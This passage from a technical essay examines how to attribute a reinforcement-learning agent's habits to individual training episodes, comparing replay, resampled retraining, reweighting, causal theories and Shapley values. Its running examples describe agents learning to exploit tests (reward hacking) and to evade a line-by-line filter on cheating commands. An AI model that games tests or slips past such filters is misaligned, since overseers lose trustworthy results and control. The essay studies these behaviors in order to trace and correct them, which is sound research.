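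Opposite signs are familiar in causal inference. Pearl's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk too, so its total effect could be lower than its direct effect or even negative. He argues that the direct effect is more useful to science here because it reflects a stable biological relationship that doesn't depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant. This argument is weaker for the bandit, where the direct effect is negative only because of the learning rule and the size of the second step.

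### How special the reversal is

The wide range of effects in the exploit example requires much less than a reversed sign does. The behavior only has to be rare at first and the agent has to learn it quickly. Deng and colleagues observed this in some of their real coding runs, where a policy that hacked very little at first discovered an exploit and rapidly amplified it.

Large steps are one requirement for the reversal. In Rege's construction, the second learning rate has to be greater than 1. Rege uses 1.5, which is more than five times the first learning rate, and a single reward takes the policy from 50 to 95 percent. Rege shows that sufficiently small steps rule out the reversal if the policy also keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

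Both arms must also give a reward almost every time. An unrewarded second pull preserves the original positive push, so too many such pulls make expected replay positive again. With $\eta_2 = 1.5$, arm 0 must give a reward more than about 83 percent of the time, and no other value of $\eta_2$ lowers that threshold if the rest of the setup stays the same.

The learning rule, which divides by the chosen action's probability, is unusual for language models. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that natural policy gradient does the same division for a softmax policy, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities. Natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how parameter changes affect the policy's probabilities. With most baselines (the amount subtracted from each reward), the variance of its updates grows without bound as the policy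 approaches certainty, while the variance of ordinary policy gradient updates stays bounded.

Chung and colleagues also describe what they call committal behavior. If the baseline is low, nearly every action the agent takes becomes more likely, even a poor one, and the agent then repeats it. They tested this with a baseline of −1 on a bandit with one arm that always paid 1 and another that always paid 0. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs settled on the worse arm, from the smallest step size to the largest. Rege's bandit has no baseline and its worse arm usually pays, so the agent tends to settle on whichever arm it pulls second. That is why the change in futures contributes as much as 0.242.

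Under ordinary policy gradient, as described in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the chosen action's score rises by the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and one minus the action's probability. Like the importance-weighted step, this step shrinks as the action becomes more likely, but it can't grow without limit when the action is rare. The difference matters most for rare actions. Suppose an action has probability 0.1 just before it is chosen and rewarded a second time. Under the importance-weighted rule, the second update reverses the earlier push if it raises the probability past about 0.25. Under the ordinary rule with no baseline, it must raise the probability past 0.999 to do so. If the action's probability is instead 0.5 before the second update, the threshold is 0.88 under both rules.

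A negative replay score for one log is therefore easier to get than a negative average over futures. Under the importance-weighted rule, a moderate step on a rare action is enough to make a single log's score negative. But the agent starts most futures with a different action, and those futures usually preserve the positive push. Rege chose an even split between the arms before the second round, where a reward for either arm reverses the push.

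Under the halfway rule in the exploit example, no history can produce a reversal. Every later exploit halves the difference between the two policies and every honest episode leaves it unchanged, so the first exploit's effect on the final $p$, as measured by replay, is always positive.

The sign changes that Liu and colleagues found in the lunar-landing game came from comparing a short horizon with a long one, not from comparing different definitions.

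## How much do the definitions differ in real training, and can one stand in for another?

In the three-round exploit example, the first exploit's effect was 0.11 under replay and 0.58 under resampled retraining. Whether real training produces gaps like that matters because replay is much faster, since it needs only the training passes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, timed the training of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Generating a batch of attempts took 320 seconds on average, and a training pass took 36.

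### Why replays alone can't settle it

Rege proves that, in general, no number of replays can determine the resampled effect. His example has two rounds. The first episode always goes the same way, and learning from it with weight $w$ sets the policy's only parameter to $\theta = w - 1$, so $\theta$ is 0 in the actual run ($w = 1$) and −1 if we remove the episode ($w = 0$). The second episode's outcome is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the data respond to the policy. The second update then replaces $\theta$ with that outcome, and the target is the final value of $\theta$.

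Suppose an investigator knows how likely each continuation was in the unaltered run, and can replay every continuation with any weight on the first episode. Each outcome has probability 1/2 in that run, because $\theta = 0$ gives $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for every $\gamma$. Replaying a 1 always ends at 1 and a 0 at 0, so every replay effect is zero. Nothing the investigator knows depends on $\gamma$, but the effect under resampling does. The expected final value is then $\sigma(\gamma(w-1))$, and its derivative at $w = 1$ is $\gamma/4$. If we remove the episode completely, the effect is $\tfrac12 - \sigma(-\gamma)$, which is +0.48 for $\gamma = 4$ and −0.48 for $\gamma = -4$.

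The theorem assumes that the investigator doesn't know how the data would change under a different policy. A lab that has kept its model's weights knows a good deal about this, because it can compute how likely the altered policy is to take any action.

### When logs are enough

Rege also identifies a class of training loops in which that knowledge is sufficient. Split each episode into a context $x$ (such as the bug report), an action $a$ and a reward $r$, and suppose that its probability factors as

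$$K_s(x,a,r \mid \theta, \text{history}) = D_s(x \mid \text{history})\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\;P_s(r \mid x, a, \text{history}).$$

The policy's parameters appear only in the middle factor. When we compare the probability of a continuation with and without the removal, the other two factors cancel, and what remains is a product of action probabilities:

$$\Lambda_w(c) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta_s^{w}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s^{1}}(a_s \mid x_s)}, \qquad \Psi(w) = \sum_c Q_1(c \mid h)\,\Lambda_w(c)\,G_w(c).$$

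So we can replay continuations from the unaltered run, weight each one by $\Lambda_w$, and get the resampled average without letting the altered policy act.

In the exploit example, a future with two honest episodes gets a weight of 4, because the agent that skipped the first lesson is four times as likely to produce it. A future with two exploits gets a weight of 0.13. The weighted average of the replayed endpoints is 0.1979, exactly the value from resampling. But the formula needs the whole distribution of futures, and an investigator usually has only one. A single log would give an estimate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which future happened. The investigator would still have to generate more continuations from the prefix, but one set could serve every episode in the same batch, since they share that prefix.

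The factorization allows $D_s$ and $P_s$ to depend on the history in ways that nobody can write down. If the Qwen team added its blocking rule purely because of what it saw in the logged episodes, that reaction cancels from the ratio. But if a team tests a checkpoint privately and changes the training tasks in response, the parameters affect the contexts in a way that the log doesn't record. Rege shows that when such a dependence is unknown, we can't recover the effect from logs, even if we know the action probabilities and the update rule.

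There is also an overlap condition, which requires that the actual policy could have produced any future that the altered policy could. A language model that samples from its full distribution formally satisfies this, since every token has some probability, but one whose sampler cuts off unlikely tokens may not. Even when the condition holds, it can be useless in practice. If the actual agent now cheats on 99 percent of attempts, the probability that it makes ten honest attempts in a row is $10^{-20}$, whereas an agent that never learned to cheat might make almost only honest attempts.

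Long runs also make the weights unstable. As a rule of thumb, the average of $\Lambda^2$ is the number of reweighted logs needed to match one direct retraining. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely options, and the removal shifts the probability by 0.0001. A batch of 500 attempts with 10,000 tokens each multiplies the average of $\Lambda^2$ by only $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. If the shift stays the same for 100 batches, the factor is $e^{20}$, so matching one retraining would take about 485 million logs.

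### Do small steps make the gap small?

If reweighting is impractical, we might hope that replay is close enough without it. For the two-armed bandit, Rege proves that the gap between the resampled influence and expected replay is at most

$$\frac{L_F\,(T-t)}{16\,c^3}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u,$$

provided that the policy's probabilities stay between $c$ and $1-c$ and no learning rate exceeds $c/(1-c)$. $L_F$ bounds how fast the target changes with the policy. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the influence of an episode shrinks only in proportion to it. Replay then becomes accurate as the steps get smaller.

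But with a fixed number of rounds and ever smaller steps, the policy hardly moves, and people who lower the learning rate usually train for longer. Suppose we do that with Rege's learning rule, in a case where exploits earn 1 and honest work earns 0. Each exploit raises the log-odds of exploiting by $\eta/p$. Exploits occur with probability $p$, so the log-odds rise by $\eta$ per episode on average, whatever $p$ is. Under resampling, a small early push to the log-odds therefore survives to the end of training at its original size. Under replay, each recorded exploit multiplies the push by $1 - \eta(1-p)/p$, and over many small steps these factors multiply to $p_{\text{start}}/p_{\text{end}}$. This gives

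$$\frac{\text{resampled influence}}{\text{replay influence}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{end}}}{p_{\text{start}}}.$$

If training raises the exploit from 10 to 50 percent of attempts, resampling gives the first exploit five times as much influence as replay does, whatever the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, this rise takes about 2,200 episodes, and the influence is 0.0025 under resampling and 0.0005 under replay. The run meets all of Rege's conditions, but his bound on the gap between the two influences is about 300, for a target that can't exceed 1. His theorem is correct, but it doesn't justify substituting replay for resampling when training greatly amplifies a behavior.

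Liu and colleagues prove a bound for PPO-style training with many parameters. Let $A_t$ be the factor by which round $t$ multiplies an earlier push to the parameters if the data stay fixed, and $C_t$ the factor if the data respond. Over $H$ rounds,

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t - \prod_t A_t\Big\| \le \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\big)\prod_t \|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

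Here $G$ bounds the gradients, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature of the loss, and $L_{\max}$ bounds how sharply episode probabilities respond to the parameters. The learning rate must start at $\eta_0$ divided by the number of optimizer steps per round and fall in proportion to one over the number of rounds since the removed record. The product $\eta_0\Lambda$ must also be below 1.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap grows only logarithmically with $H$ when $\eta_0\Lambda$ is small, but this also requires $\alpha(1+\log H)$ to be small. If $\alpha$ is 1, the bracket is already 26 after ten rounds. With a constant learning rate, the more general form of their theorem allows the gap to compound from round to round. The right-hand side also multiplies together the largest stretch that each $A_t$ could cause. The actual optimization effect may be much smaller than that product, so the gap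 could be small compared with the bound and still large compared with the effect.

Another theorem in the same paper covers the error of the first-order estimate, ignoring minibatch noise. It requires a smaller learning rate when there are more rounds, so it also limits how much training can follow the removed record.

### Experiments on control tasks

Because the theory leaves much open, the best evidence comes from retraining. Liu and colleagues compared retraining results with RL-IF's estimates, both with and without the sampling effect. They also tested TracIn, an older gradient score of the same kind as Hu and colleagues' one-round scores.

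They trained for two consecutive rounds on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each of 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, they removed the subset and retrained 32 times with newly collected later data. They averaged the change in the target over the 32 runs, then checked whether subsets with higher total scores had larger measured effects. They repeated this with three seeds.

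On FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice, they removed single records instead. They estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs, again using a window of two rounds and allowing later data to change.

| Correlation with resampled retraining | TracIn | Optimization effect only | Both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (rank correlation) | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
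| HalfCheetah (rank correlation) | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| FrozenLake (Pearson correlation) | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On the two robots, adding the sampling effect made essentially no difference. On FrozenLake, it raised the average correlation by 0.23, but that is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. TracIn also scored slightly higher there than the optimization-only version, but the difference was much smaller than the margin of error. I take the FrozenLake result as only a hint that the sampling effect can matter.

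To explain the difference between tasks, Liu and colleagues measured the curvature $\Lambda$, the sensitivity $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ and the learning rate $\eta$, and combined them into a ratio, $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$:

| Task | $\Lambda$ | $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ | $\eta$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

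The ratio is about 18,000 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant, which fits the correlations. But most of that factor comes from dividing by the curvature, which the paper's bound doesn't do. For small steps, the relative gap in one round is roughly $G\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ times the learning rate times the number of optimizer steps. Without the division, FrozenLake exceeds the other two tasks by a factor of only about ten, before accounting for gradient size and the number of steps.

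The measurements also show that the theorem doesn't cover Ant. The theorem requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be below 1. On Ant, the learning rate times the curvature is 0.24 per optimizer step, and a round has at least 20 steps because it makes 20 passes over the data, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least 4.8.

### What the matching correlations can tell us

The results for Ant and HalfCheetah are the main evidence that replay can stand in for resampling, but they are weaker than they appear. Liu and colleagues compared two estimates, the two versions of RL-IF, with the same resampled retraining. They didn't replay the removals on Ant and HalfCheetah and compare the results with resampling. If the computed sampling term is tiny, the two versions give almost the same scores, so their correlations with anything will match. The true sampling effect could still be large if the formula underestimates it,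 as it may when it leaves out the probability of reaching each situation.

The scores could be missing much of the real effect. Their Pearson correlations with the measured effects were about 0.18 on Ant and 0.27 on HalfCheetah, so they account for roughly 3 and 7 percent of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that remains after averaging 32 runs. We could estimate how much by splitting the runs into two halves and correlating the effects measured in each. If the halves agreed well, most of the unexplained variation would be a real effect that neither version captures.

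The two-round window also gives the sampling effect little chance to build up, compared with the 500 rounds of a full run on these tasks. The altered policy collects only one new batch, and the window ends before anything it learns from that batch can affect a third batch. In the bandit calculation above, the gap between replay and resampling depended on how much more common the behavior became, and few behaviors change much in frequency over two rounds.

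Another concern is that each removal was as large as a whole round of data, which is 4,096 records under the settings listed for these robots. The test also assumes that the effect of a group of records is the sum of their individual effects. Its target was an estimate of reward based on the final policy's own episodes. Liu and colleagues show that this estimate matches the actual change in reward only when the parameters change slightly.

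The comparison between tasks is harder to interpret because the optimizer differed. RL-IF's formula assumes plain gradient descent, which Liu and colleagues used on FrozenLake, but they trained Ant and HalfCheetah with Adam. Removing a record also changes the running averages that Adam uses to scale its steps, and the formula leaves out that change.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters on fixed datasets, where replay is the only target. They replayed runs with an example removed from one step, and compared the results with two estimates. One assumed plain gradient descent and the other followed AdamW, the variant of Adam that had trained the models. These are some of the rank correlations with actual retraining:

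| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The low correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah may therefore come partly from the optimizer, and the higher ones on FrozenLake may have little to do with curvature.

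Deng, Hu and colleagues found that, even with the right optimizer, errors grew with the learning rate and the number of updates remaining. In tests on handwritten digits, their scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but much less well early on. They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining, and these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. They didn't test reinforcement learning, but the pattern suggests that a derivative-based score for a cheat early in a long run could be a poor estimate of the replay effect. The replay effect could also be a poor estimate of the resampled effect.

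Liu and colleagues checked the first of these steps separately, holding the later data fixed. RL-IF's scores correlated highly with actual replay, and the correlation fell slowly as the window grew from one round to five. TracIn's scores correlated well only for one round. In lunar landing, the influence of some records, such as moments when the agent steadied the lander, changed sign over a longer window, which is another reason not to use a one-round score in place of a longer one.

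### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues also applied their filter, RINSE, while training GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. Each of 300 rounds collected 64 continuations. RINSE used windows of two rounds and discarded the worst 10 percent of the data. Averaged over three seeds, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as filtering by one-round scores. They measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit flaws in the reward classifier.

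This is good evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning data, and replay is the right definition for that task. But the experiment didn't include the sampling effect, and it compared learning curves. It didn't compare the predicted effects of removing particular episodes with the measured effects. A filter can speed up training simply by removing noisy data.

Other work on language models also measures which data help the model now, and doesn't compare replay with resampling. Shu, Zhang and Hullman, in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), use attribution scores during PPO training to find and discard attempts whose reasoning looks spurious. Zhu and colleagues score training prompts using attempts that the initial model generated before training. They adjust for later changes in the model with probability ratios, and rely on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting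 point so that those ratios stay manageable. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10 percent of prompts in each stage, it needed 2.66 times fewer steps than with the full dataset. They found that gradients from the old attempts approximate gradients from new ones "to a certain extent".

Nautiyal comes closer to a test, because he planted a habit and knew which attempts had earned extra reward for it. In an early version of his setup, removing those attempts and retraining lowered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. So the rewarded attempts, as a group, strengthened the habit.

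The attribution scores did much worse at finding the responsible attempts. When Nautiyal scored whole training steps, the best methods found them four to five times as often as chance, but so did ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the habit. Gradient size worked because the planted rewards created differences within groups, and GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ. Among the steps with such differences to learn from, every method was close to chance.

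Scores for single attempts changed with the random draw of responses. A score of 0.5 means that a method separates attempts with the habit from attempts without it no better than chance. After Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the text was, a gradient-based method scored 0.62 on one set of responses, which would count as a success, but 0.53 on a new set from the same checkpoint, which was indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal tested simple gradient scores, not full replays, so the results show how unreliable these low-compute estimates are but don't settle the choice between definitions.

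### The noise in removing one episode

Direct comparisons are lacking partly because the effect of a single episode is so hard to measure. In the robot experiments, Liu and colleagues used large subsets instead of single records because removing one record usually changed the final policy very little, while retraining results varied a lot by chance.

We can estimate how many runs it would take. If final scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and we train $n$ times with the episode and $n$ times without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an effect of size $\delta$ to be twice its standard error, we need

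$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs on each side. With the 24-point standard deviation of Nautiyal's three runs, an effect of one point takes about 4,600 runs on each side, an effect of five points takes about 180, and an effect of ten points takes 46. Runs that branch from a late prefix should vary less than whole runs do, and coupled seeds may reduce the number further.

By the same formula, the errors that matter most are easier to detect, because they occur when replay gives an episode almost no credit but its resampled effect is large. The first exploit in the three-round example had a resampled effect of 58 points, which would be clear after a handful of runs on each side of the comparison. An investigator who can run a few dozen retrainings from a saved checkpoint won't be able to rank ordinary episodes, but should be able to find out whether replay has missed a major cause.

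## What if other episodes would have taught the same thing?

Even a perfect estimate of the resampled effect can be close to zero for the episode that started a behavior. If the policy would soon have found the same behavior anyway, removing the first success only delays it, and the policies trained with and without that episode look alike by the end of training. Replay can also miss the episode's influence, because later successes stay in the log.

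### Copies in the log and rediscovery by the policy

In the three-round exploit example, where the agent started at a probability of 0.1, the first exploit had a resampled effect of 0.58. Suppose training runs for 50 rounds after the first episode instead of two. An agent that learned from the first exploit starts those rounds at 0.55 and almost certainly ends very close to 1. An agent that did not learn from it starts at 0.1 and has a $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent, chance of never finding the exploit. Once it finds the exploit, its probability also rises to 0.55, and it follows the same course a little later. Its final probability averages 0.994, so the effect of the first exploit drops from 0.58 to 0.006.

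If the starting probability is 0.001 instead, the agent that learns from the first exploit still ends near 1, but an agent that skips it has a 95 percent chance ($0.999^{50}$) of never finding the exploit. The second agent's final probability averages 0.05, so the effect is 0.95. The episode is nearly necessary here, though the same kind of episode was dispensable in the other run, only because this policy would have tried the exploit again much less often.

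Replay gives nearly the same result for these two runs. If the agent exploited the test in all 50 later rounds, each replayed exploit halves the gap between the two policies, so a gap of about 0.5 shrinks to less than $10^{-15}$ in either run. Redundancy among the recorded episodes therefore makes the first exploit's influence look negligible under replay, however rare the exploit originally was. Rediscovery has this effect only under resampling, and only if the policy is likely to find the exploit again in the time left.

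Replay can show an influence that resampling doesn't. Suppose one unusually large update raises the agent's probability of exploiting from 0.1 to nearly 1. Under GRPO, the later exploits in the log then produce no update, because every attempt in a group earns the same reward. If replay skips the large update, the agent stays at 0.1, so the episode's effect is about 0.9. With resampling, the agent collects its own episodes and would almost certainly find the exploit again, so the effect would be close to zero.

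A second exploit in the same batch can hide the first one's influence under both definitions, because resampling also leaves the rest of the batch unchanged.

Real batches contain hundreds of attempts, so rediscovery can be much faster than in the toy run. A policy that tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts has a 39 percent chance of trying it at least once in a batch of 500, and a 99 percent chance within ten batches. An investigator can estimate the starting probability without retraining, by sampling attempts from a checkpoint saved just before the episode. If 3,000 attempts contain no exploit, the starting probability is likely below 0.001. That probability may change as training continues. The Qwen team's agent began trying to use the network as it grew more capable, which suggests that later policies would have been more likely to find that exploit even without the first success.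 An agent that gets better at honest repairs might instead try exploits less often.

### Dependence and production

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), starts with counterfactual dependence. If two events both occurred, and the second would not have occurred without the first, then the second depends causally on the first. Remove-one definitions all measure some version of this. But Lewis doesn't equate causation with dependence, because in cases he calls preemption, one event causes an effect that a backup would otherwise have caused. The effect then depends on neither of them. Lewis therefore looks for a chain of dependence. If an intermediate event depends on the first event, and the effect depends on the intermediate event, then the first event is a cause, even if the effect would have occurred without it.

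The 1973 article covers only deterministic worlds. In his later *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis extends the idea to chance events. An effect depends on a cause if its chance, measured immediately after the cause, would have been much lower without it. For a target that either happens or doesn't, comparing these chances nearly gives the prefix effect. One difference is that Lewis uses the ratio of the two chances, while the prefix effect subtracts one from the other. For Lewis, raising a chance from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as much as raising it from 10 to 100 percent, but the prefix effects are 0.009 and 0.9.

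Let the outcome be whether the final policy exploits the test at least half the time. In the run that starts at 0.001, skipping the first lesson lowers the chance of this outcome from 100 to 5 percent, so the outcome depends on the first exploit. In the run that starts at 0.1, the chance falls only to 99.5 percent, so the outcome barely depends on it. Still, if we put the untrained policy back at the start of any one round, the chance that the next round's policy exploits the test at least half the time falls from 100 to 10 percent. Each round's policy therefore depends on the previous one, in a chain that goes back to the first exploit, so by Lewis's test that exploit is a cause in both runs. The fortieth exploit is not a cause, because the policy was already exploiting the test far more than half the time.

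The chain exists only because rediscovery takes several rounds. If each round had 500 attempts, the untrained policy would find about 50 exploits in its first batch, and putting that policy back for one round might make very little difference. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall (2004) discusses cases like this as late preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw clearly caused the breakage, but the breakage doesn't depend on her throw or on any moment of her rock's flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory.

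Hall concludes that we use two concepts of causation. One is dependence, and the other is production, in which one event helps to bring another about. Production is transitive and works through a continuous sequence of intermediate events. It is also intrinsic, which means that whether a process produces its effect depends only on the process and the laws of nature, not on what else happens nearby. So Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's would have broken it anyway.

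In the training runs, the first exploit led to an update, which led to more exploits and further updates. This sequence produced the habit whether the policy started at 0.1 or at 0.001. The chance of rediscovering the exploit is a backup cause, like Billy's rock. Resampled retraining takes that chance into account, so it measures how much the habit depended on the first exploit and can miss that the first exploit produced it.

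Dependence can also occur without production. In Hall's example, Billy is now a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot down Suzy's bomber, hundreds of miles away. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but no physical process connects him to it. Similarly, suppose a training run has a filter that blocks cheating commands but reads only one line at a time, and an honest episode teaches the agent to split its commands over several lines. If the agent would never have learned to cheat if the filter had kept blocking its attempts, its cheating habit depends on that episode. Resampled retraining gives the episode full credit, but replay gives it almost none because the successful cheats remain in the log.

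Lewis also describes a cause that makes its effect less likely. Someone throws a switch that replaces a reliable system with an unreliable one, which happens to work. Similarly, an agent might learn a fragile exploit and stop exploring before it finds a sturdier one. If the fragile exploit takes hold in 60 percent of continuations, and the agent would otherwise have learned the sturdier one in 90 percent, the first fragile success has a prefix effect of −0.3 on whether the agent cheats. That success still causes the cheating in the runs where the fragile exploit takes hold.

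Replay, with the later data held fixed, is also a test of dependence, even though it stays within the recorded run. A running account of the recorded changes is closer to production. In the run that starts at 0.1, the first exploit raised the probability by 0.45, the second by 0.225 and the third by 0.1125, and the steps add up to the total change. Khadivpour and colleagues devised a score that keeps this kind of account for a network's weights. These numbers are the same whether or not the policy would have rediscovered the exploit. But in this account, the first exploit gets credit only for its own step, and if production is transitive, it should also get credit for helping to cause the later exploits.

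### Holding other facts fixed

Another approach is to ask whether the outcome would have depended on the event if certain other things had been different. Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of actual causation tests for this dependence while holding some other facts at specified values. For example, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touches the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

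For a training log, an obvious contingency is that the model learned nothing from any other exploit. Under that contingency, the first exploit raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55, but so does the fortieth if it is the only one we replay. To distinguish the episode that started the habit from one that came long afterward, we have to keep what the model learned before the episode and change only what follows.

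Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency describe the difference between the two runs more directly. Necessity is again the share of runs with the habit that would have lacked it without the lesson. Sufficiency is the share of runs with neither the lesson nor the habit that would have had the habit with the lesson. If the habit means exploiting the test at least half the time, learning from the first exploit guarantees it, so sufficiency is 1 whether the policy started at 0.1 or 0.001. Necessity is 0.5 percent for the policy that started at 0.1 and 95 percent for the one that started at 0.001. These figures don't depend on how we couple the random numbers here, because the lesson always produces the habit.

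Philosophers haven't settled on a single theory of causation. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, responds to Hall by proposing one underlying causal reality with two levels of discourse about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main approaches gives a complete reductive account, though some distinguish useful concepts such as contributing and actual causes. Those distinctions may be enough for attribution.

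### Removing or blocking the whole group

The most direct way to handle redundancy is to remove similar episodes together. In the run that starts at 0.1, replaying the log without any of its 51 exploits leaves the agent at 0.1, so the group has an effect of 0.9 even though each exploit alone has an effect of almost zero. Nautiyal saw a similar result on a smaller scale, when retraining without any of the specially rewarded attempts weakened the planted habit.

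But the removal has to be almost complete. If a search finds only 49 of the 51 exploits, the replayed agent still reaches 0.775. An investigator who sees little change after removing those 49 might wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. We also can't tell from the group effect which exploit came first or which one the agent could have done without.

Removing recorded exploits doesn't prevent rediscovery if the agent then collects new episodes. To prevent it, we have to resample with a block, which gives zero weight to the episode and to every later exploit that the altered agent tries. The altered agent then stays at the probability it had just before the episode. Compared with the actual run, the first exploit has an effect of 0.9, the second 0.45 and the third 0.225, while the fortieth has almost none. These effects can't be added up, because each one includes everything the actual agent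 learned from later exploits. If we block later exploits in both runs, only the episode's own step remains, which is 0.45 for the first exploit.

A block also needs a rule for what counts as the same exploit, which can be difficult to write, as the Qwen team found. If the rule is too narrow, the altered agent learns a variant and the measured effect shrinks. If it is too broad, the block removes legitimate skills and we learn less about cheating from the comparison. Under GRPO, we should also recompute each group's advantages without the blocked exploits.

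### Measuring the delay

We could ask how much later the habit would have developed without the episode, rather than whether the final policy has it. In the exploit example, the altered agent reaches the other agent's starting point when it finds its first exploit. The average delay is therefore one divided by the starting probability, which is 10 rounds if the agent starts at 0.1 and 1,000 rounds if it starts at 0.001.

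Unlike the final effect, this number doesn't shrink as training gets longer. It also explains why the effect disappeared in one run but not the other, because 50 rounds is five times the average delay in the first run and a twentieth of it in the second. SimHack already predicts a target of this kind, the time at which hacking becomes dominant.

However, delay is a noisy measure. With a starting probability of 0.1, the time until rediscovery has a standard deviation of 9.5 rounds, so estimating the average delay with a standard error of one round takes about 90 retrainings.

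Hall gives two reasons why timing can't define causation. Events that aren't causes can affect timing, as when a gust of wind slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. An episode that teaches the agent to run tests more often might bring the discovery of the exploit forward by a few rounds without teaching the exploit. And a cause may not affect timing at all. Hall credits Steve Yablo with a version in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" that will break the bottle in exactly the same way, at exactly the same time, if Suzy's rock strays slightly. Another exploit in the same batch can serve as a similar backup in training, because the agent learns from it at the same moment.

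### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Applied to training data, they add episodes one at a time in a random order and record how much each addition changes the result. If $v(S)$ is the result of training on a set $S$ of episodes, and $P_\pi(i)$ contains the episodes that come before episode $i$ in order $\pi$, then

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\big].$$

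Leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding an episode to all the others, when copies have already taught the lesson. The Shapley value also includes the effect of adding it to smaller sets, where it may be the first to teach that lesson. If $v(S)$ is the final exploit probability when we replay only the exploits in $S$, the Shapley values of the 51 exploits sum to 0.9. Each is about 0.018, because the exploits are interchangeable under the halfway rule.

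This table compares the measures for a run in which the agent exploits the test every time:

| Exploit | Removed under replay | Removed under resampling | Its own recorded step | Removed, with later exploits blocked | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, starting at 0.1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Second, starting at 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| Fortieth, starting at 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
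| First, starting at 0.001 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.020 |

Only resampling shows a large difference between the first exploit in the run that starts at 0.1 and the first in the run that starts at 0.001. The recorded steps and the blocked comparison clearly separate the first exploit from the fortieth, but the Shapley value does not clearly separate either pair.

In *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Shapley values on a small control problem where a policy steers a noisy linear system efficiently. They used a fixed set of 50 trajectories, so the experiment had no sampling effect. They expected trajectories that covered more of the system's possible movements to be more valuable, but under ordinary policy gradient the correlation between coverage and Shapley value was −0.38. When they rescaled the system's states to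 make the gradients similarly noisy for every trajectory, the correlation became +0.29. They attribute the negative correlation to narrow trajectories producing noisier gradients, which help the policy escape places where learning stalls. An episode's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on what the episode contains.

The scores were poor guides to which data to discard. Li and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20 percent of trajectories and retrained (a return closer to zero is better):

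| Data removed | Final return |
|---|---|
| None | −16,412 |
| Random 20 percent | about −37,000 |
| Lowest 20 percent by leave-one-out | −49,236 |
| Lowest 20 percent by Shapley value | −222,496 |

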